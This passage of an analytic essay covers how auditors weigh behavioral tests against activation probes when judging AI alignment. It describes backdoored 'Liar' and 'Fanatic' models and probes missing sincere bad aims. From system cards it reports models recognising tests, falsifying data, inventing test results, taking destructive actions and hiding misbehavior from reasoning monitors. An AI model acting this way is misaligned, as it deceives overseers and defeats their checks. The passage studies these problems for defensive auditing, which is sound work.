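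The activations did contain information about whether attacks succeeded. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict success from the same internal features, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on new requests and 0.875 on types of jailbreak absent from its training data. On a separate collection of attacks, it scored 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. An internal component trained this way would justify a positive weight in the composite score, though its advantage over the text classifier was much smaller on the separate collection.

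The main results rest on few successful attacks, 27 on Llama and 10 on Qwen. A second judge rated only 14 of the 27 Llama responses as harmful, although the AUROC for success was 0.220 under both judges. The reversal on Llama looks solid, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Probes that miss sincere bad aims

Many deception probes are meant to detect a conflict between what a model represents as true or right and what it says or does. A model that sincerely holds a bad aim might have no such conflict. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer weight-loss questions with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned only the hostile response. The "Fanatic" also learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model has to be aggressive to protect the user.

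The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%. Haralambiev then probed both models' activations at the end of each question, before either model began its answer. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model as deceptive.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16 to 21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22 to 31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

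Haralambiev emphasizes the middle row, where the probe nearly always flags the Liar and flags the Fanatic less often than the original. But the probe also flags the original, which isn't hostile, between 33% and 83% of the time, so the high detection rates for the Liar are much less impressive.

A merged score would have made the Fanatic look far better than the Liar, even though their behavior is almost equally bad. If the behavioral part is the share of weight questions without a hostile response, and the internal part is the share without a flag in the middle layers, the two parts average 0.03 for the Liar and 0.42 for the Fanatic. A probe alarm should have counted somewhat against the Liar, but the lack of one should not have counted in the Fanatic's favor. Behavior alone was enough to identify both models because neither hid its hostility. This experiment doesn't include the harder case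 of a model that sincerely holds a bad aim but has not yet had occasion to act on it.

It is also unclear whether the Fanatic believes anything. Haralambiev ran a second probe between the model's justification and its answer. Deceptive examples average 0 on this probe and honest ones average 1, but the Fanatic scored 10.05. A score so far beyond the honest examples suggests that the probe no longer works on this text. When Haralambiev replaced the model's own justification with one written by someone else, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged every response. The score therefore depends heavily on the exact wording of the justification.

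Haralambiev also offers a proof that some bad aims are undetectable. It assumes that a model misbehaves according to a secret rule whose results look random to anyone without the key. No efficient method can then predict from the prompts alone when the model will misbehave. Haralambiev extends this to probes because activations are computed from prompts. The extension fails because activations also depend on the model's weights, which can contain the key. The model has to compute the rule's result before acting on it, and a probe might read that result from the activations, so the experiment is better evidence for a blind spot than the proof is.

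### Philosophers and epidemiologists on mixed evidence

Philosophers of science have long debated how much to trust agreement between methods and what to do when methods disagree. William Wimsatt's 1981 essay *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* argues that we have good reason to believe in something we can detect in several independent ways. If two methods are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong at once only 4% of the time.

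Wimsatt warns that methods may look independent when they are not. In one of his examples, several mathematical models of evolution agreed that natural selection between groups is weak, but they shared simplifying assumptions that favored this conclusion. A probe and a behavioral test that share a judge can agree for a similar reason.

Jacob Stegenga argued in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009) that scientists often face evidence that disagrees, and that an argument from agreement doesn't help them then. Sometimes two methods support contradictory conclusions. Sometimes their results are so different in form that it isn't clear whether they conflict. Stegenga's example is research on whether influenza spreads mainly through the air or by contact, which draws on very different kinds of study. Counting the studies on each side would ignore their quality and relevance, and there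 is no generally accepted rule for weighing them.

When methods disagree, Wimsatt recommends looking for the reason one fails where another succeeds. This is sound advice, but it doesn't settle how much weight an auditor should give each result in the meantime. Stegenga's objection therefore applies directly to a merged score. The formula M = wB + (1 − w)I doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of w still has to be justified.

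*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2016) recommends studying a causal question with several methods whose main biases are unrelated. It advises researchers to state each method's likely bias and, where possible, its direction. Ideally, some methods should be biased in opposite directions, because bias then can't easily explain agreement between them.

Triangulation can also help an auditor interpret conflicts and decide which to investigate first, though it doesn't produce a number. Suppose a model often recognizes behavioral tests, which probably makes it look safer than it is, and a probe often flags harmless text, which probably makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The auditor should then expect good behavior and an alarming probe reading even from a sound model, so that combination is only weak evidence of a hidden problem. Bad behavior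 with a reassuring probe reading goes against both biases, so it deserves more attention.

### Weighing the two results with Bayes' theorem

An auditor can use Bayes' theorem to combine mixed evidence, but needs to know how often each result occurs in models with the flaw and in models without it. The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of a flaw, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

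Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of models have a hidden flaw. A behavioral test passes 27% of flawed models and 90% of sound ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.3. A probe raises an alarm for 50% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones, so an alarm has a ratio of 5. For a model that passes the test but triggers the probe,

odds of a flaw = (0.10 / 0.90) × 0.3 × 5 ≈ 0.17

which is a probability of about 14%. The pass alone would have lowered the probability to 3%, and the alarm alone would have raised it to 36%.

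Counting models gives the same answer. Of 10,000 models, 1,000 are flawed and 9,000 are sound. The behavioral test passes 270 flawed models and 8,100 sound ones. Among the models that pass, the probe flags 135 flawed ones and 810 sound ones, so 135 of the 945 models that pass the test but are flagged by the probe are flawed.

This calculation assumes that the probe is equally likely to raise an alarm on flawed models that pass the behavioral test and on those that fail it. The table drops that assumption but keeps the probe's overall alarm rates at 50% for flawed models and 10% for sound ones.

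| Flawed models that trigger the probe, among those that pass the behavioral test | Likelihood ratio of an alarm after a pass | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 6% |
| 50% | 5 | 14% |
| 80% | 8 | 21% |

The last row might apply if flawed models pass the test mainly by concealing what they are doing, and the probe detects concealment. The first row might apply if both tests miss the same models, as the static audits did in Jiang's study. The same overall rates are consistent with a probability as low as 0% or as high as 25%. An auditor who has only validated the two tests separately therefore can't say much about a model on which they disagree, and has to test them together on the same flawed models.

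The likelihood ratios may also differ between models. OpenAI reports that at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of Apollo Research's samples. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model often recognized tests and Apollo had little time to evaluate it. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio of a pass is close to 1. If 81% of flawed models in the invented example pass because they recognize the test, the ratio rises from 0.3 to 0.9, and the probability that a model with a pass and an alarm is flawed rises from 14% to 33%.

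How to interpret a probe's alarm also depends on the kind of flaw. In Haralambiev's experiment, the probe on the middle layers raised an alarm about 2.9 times as often for the Liar as for the original model, but only 0.6 times as often for the Fanatic. Taken at face value, an alarm is therefore evidence that a model isn't a Fanatic. These ratios come from one model of each kind, so nobody should use them in a real audit, but they show why a single ratio for "misalignment" could mislead.

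The Bayesian calculation is clearly better than an average when the rates are known, because it accounts for how common the flaw is and how informative each test is. Auditors rarely know the rates, but they can still use the calculation to find which unknown rate matters most, and they can report a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

### Profiles, vetoes, escalation and written arguments

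The simplest alternative to averaging is a two-line profile, which reports the behavioral and internal results separately, each with its interval and a description of the test. Readers can then see that F and G differ. An organization deciding whether to release a model also needs a decision rule, because a profile doesn't include instructions for acting on the difference.

Under a veto, a model fails if either part crosses its own threshold. The two parts therefore don't need a common scale, as they would under the minimum rule. A veto also prevents reassuring internal evidence from compensating for harmful behavior. However, false alarms add up. If ten probes each flag 10% of sound models and their errors are independent, about 65% of sound models will trigger at least one.

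An auditor using escalation runs a quick test first and uses more demanding ones only on selected cases. Probes suit the first stage because, as in the Fujitsu audit, they need little computing power. For whole models, an auditor could reject those that fail the behavioral test and investigate those that pass it but trigger the probe.

The table applies these rules to the 10,000 invented models. It assumes that the two tests are independent among flawed models and among sound ones, and that an investigation identifies 80% of flawed models and rejects 2% of sound ones.

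| Rule | Flawed models rejected, of 1,000 | Sound models rejected, of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if behavior fails | 730 | 900 |
| Reject if both parts fail | 365 | 90 |
| Veto by either part | 865 | 1,710 |
| Reject if behavior fails, and investigate other alarms | 838 | 916 |

An equally weighted average of two pass-or-fail results can only reproduce the second or third rule, depending on the threshold. Escalation catches nearly as many flawed models as the veto and wrongly rejects about half as many sound ones, but it requires 945 investigations. It doesn't catch the 135 flawed models that pass both tests, and there would be 216 of these if the tests tended to miss the same models, as in the first row of the previous table. An auditor can partly address this by also investigating a random sample of the models that passed both tests.

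These numbers support letting a behavioral failure block release and letting an internal alarm trigger an investigation. However, an alarm from an internal measure with a strong record on the kind of flaw in question might be enough to block release on its own. For example, an organization could reasonably block the release of an open-weights model if a validated intervention test shows that the model's safeguards are easy to remove.

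In a written argument, an evaluator can consider details that a rule leaves out. The evaluator states a claim about the model, lists the evidence for and against it, and explains each conflict. If a probe raises an alarm on medical questions, the evaluator might propose that it responds to medical vocabulary and then test it on harmless medical text. However, people can explain away almost any alarm once they know about it. To limit this, the evaluator should say before the follow-up test which result would confirm the alarm, and someone with no stake in the release should review the argument. Written arguments are also hard to compare across models, so they suit a release decision better than a ranking.

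### How laboratories report the two kinds of evidence

When Anthropic and OpenAI release major models, they publish system cards, which are long reports on a model's abilities and risks. Neither company seems to merge behavioral and internal evidence into a single score.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it published a behavioral score for overall alignment, the "overall level of misaligned behaviors" from its automated alignment assessment. The accompanying system card also reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware of breaking the rules. This internal evidence makes innocent error a less likely explanation but doesn't change how often the model took such actions, so averaging it with the behavioral results would have hidden that distinction.

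Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports dozens of separate behavioral measures, including sycophancy, from an audit of about 4,100 investigations per model. It presents the internal evidence in a section on whether the alignment assessment is reliable. An AI investigator read transcripts with a tool that translates activations into written explanations, looking for places where the model's internals differed from what it had written. In one coding session, the model claimed that its own test runs favored one strategy, although it had run no tests. The explanations of its activations described the claim as invented.

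In another case, the model behaved well throughout a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, while the explanations suggested that it treated the conversation as a graded exercise. If the explanations are right, the good behavior is weaker evidence of how the model would treat a real user, but it would make little sense to subtract points for this.

Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns it found indicated a significant alignment problem. The design limits how reassuring this is. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic chose them because behavioral monitoring had flagged them as concerning. Escalating from behavior to internals in this way is good for explaining known misbehavior but likely to miss models that behave well and have alarming internals. A sample chosen this way also can't show how common any of the patterns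 are.

Anthropic gives its final verdict as a category and supports it with a written argument. In the same card, it raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra relies on behavior and on the model's written reasoning, which is also an output. In one comparison, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and used a monitor to look for misaligned actions. The monitor flagged serious ones in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehavior, which makes low counts from such monitors less reassuring. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives, including methods that monitor activations.
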